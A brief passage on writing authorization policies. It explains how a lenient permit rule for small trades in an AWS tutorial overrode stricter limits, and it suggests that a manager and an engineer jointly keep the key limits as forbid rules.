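Minor rules can also undermine important ones. In AWS's trading tutorial, one permit rule for trades under $25,000 stopped the stricter limits from having any effect on those trades. The shop can reduce this risk by having the manager and the engineer jointly write the most important limits as forbid rules. The manager could then change ordinary permit rules alone, and the two would meet again only to change a forbid rule or the schema.
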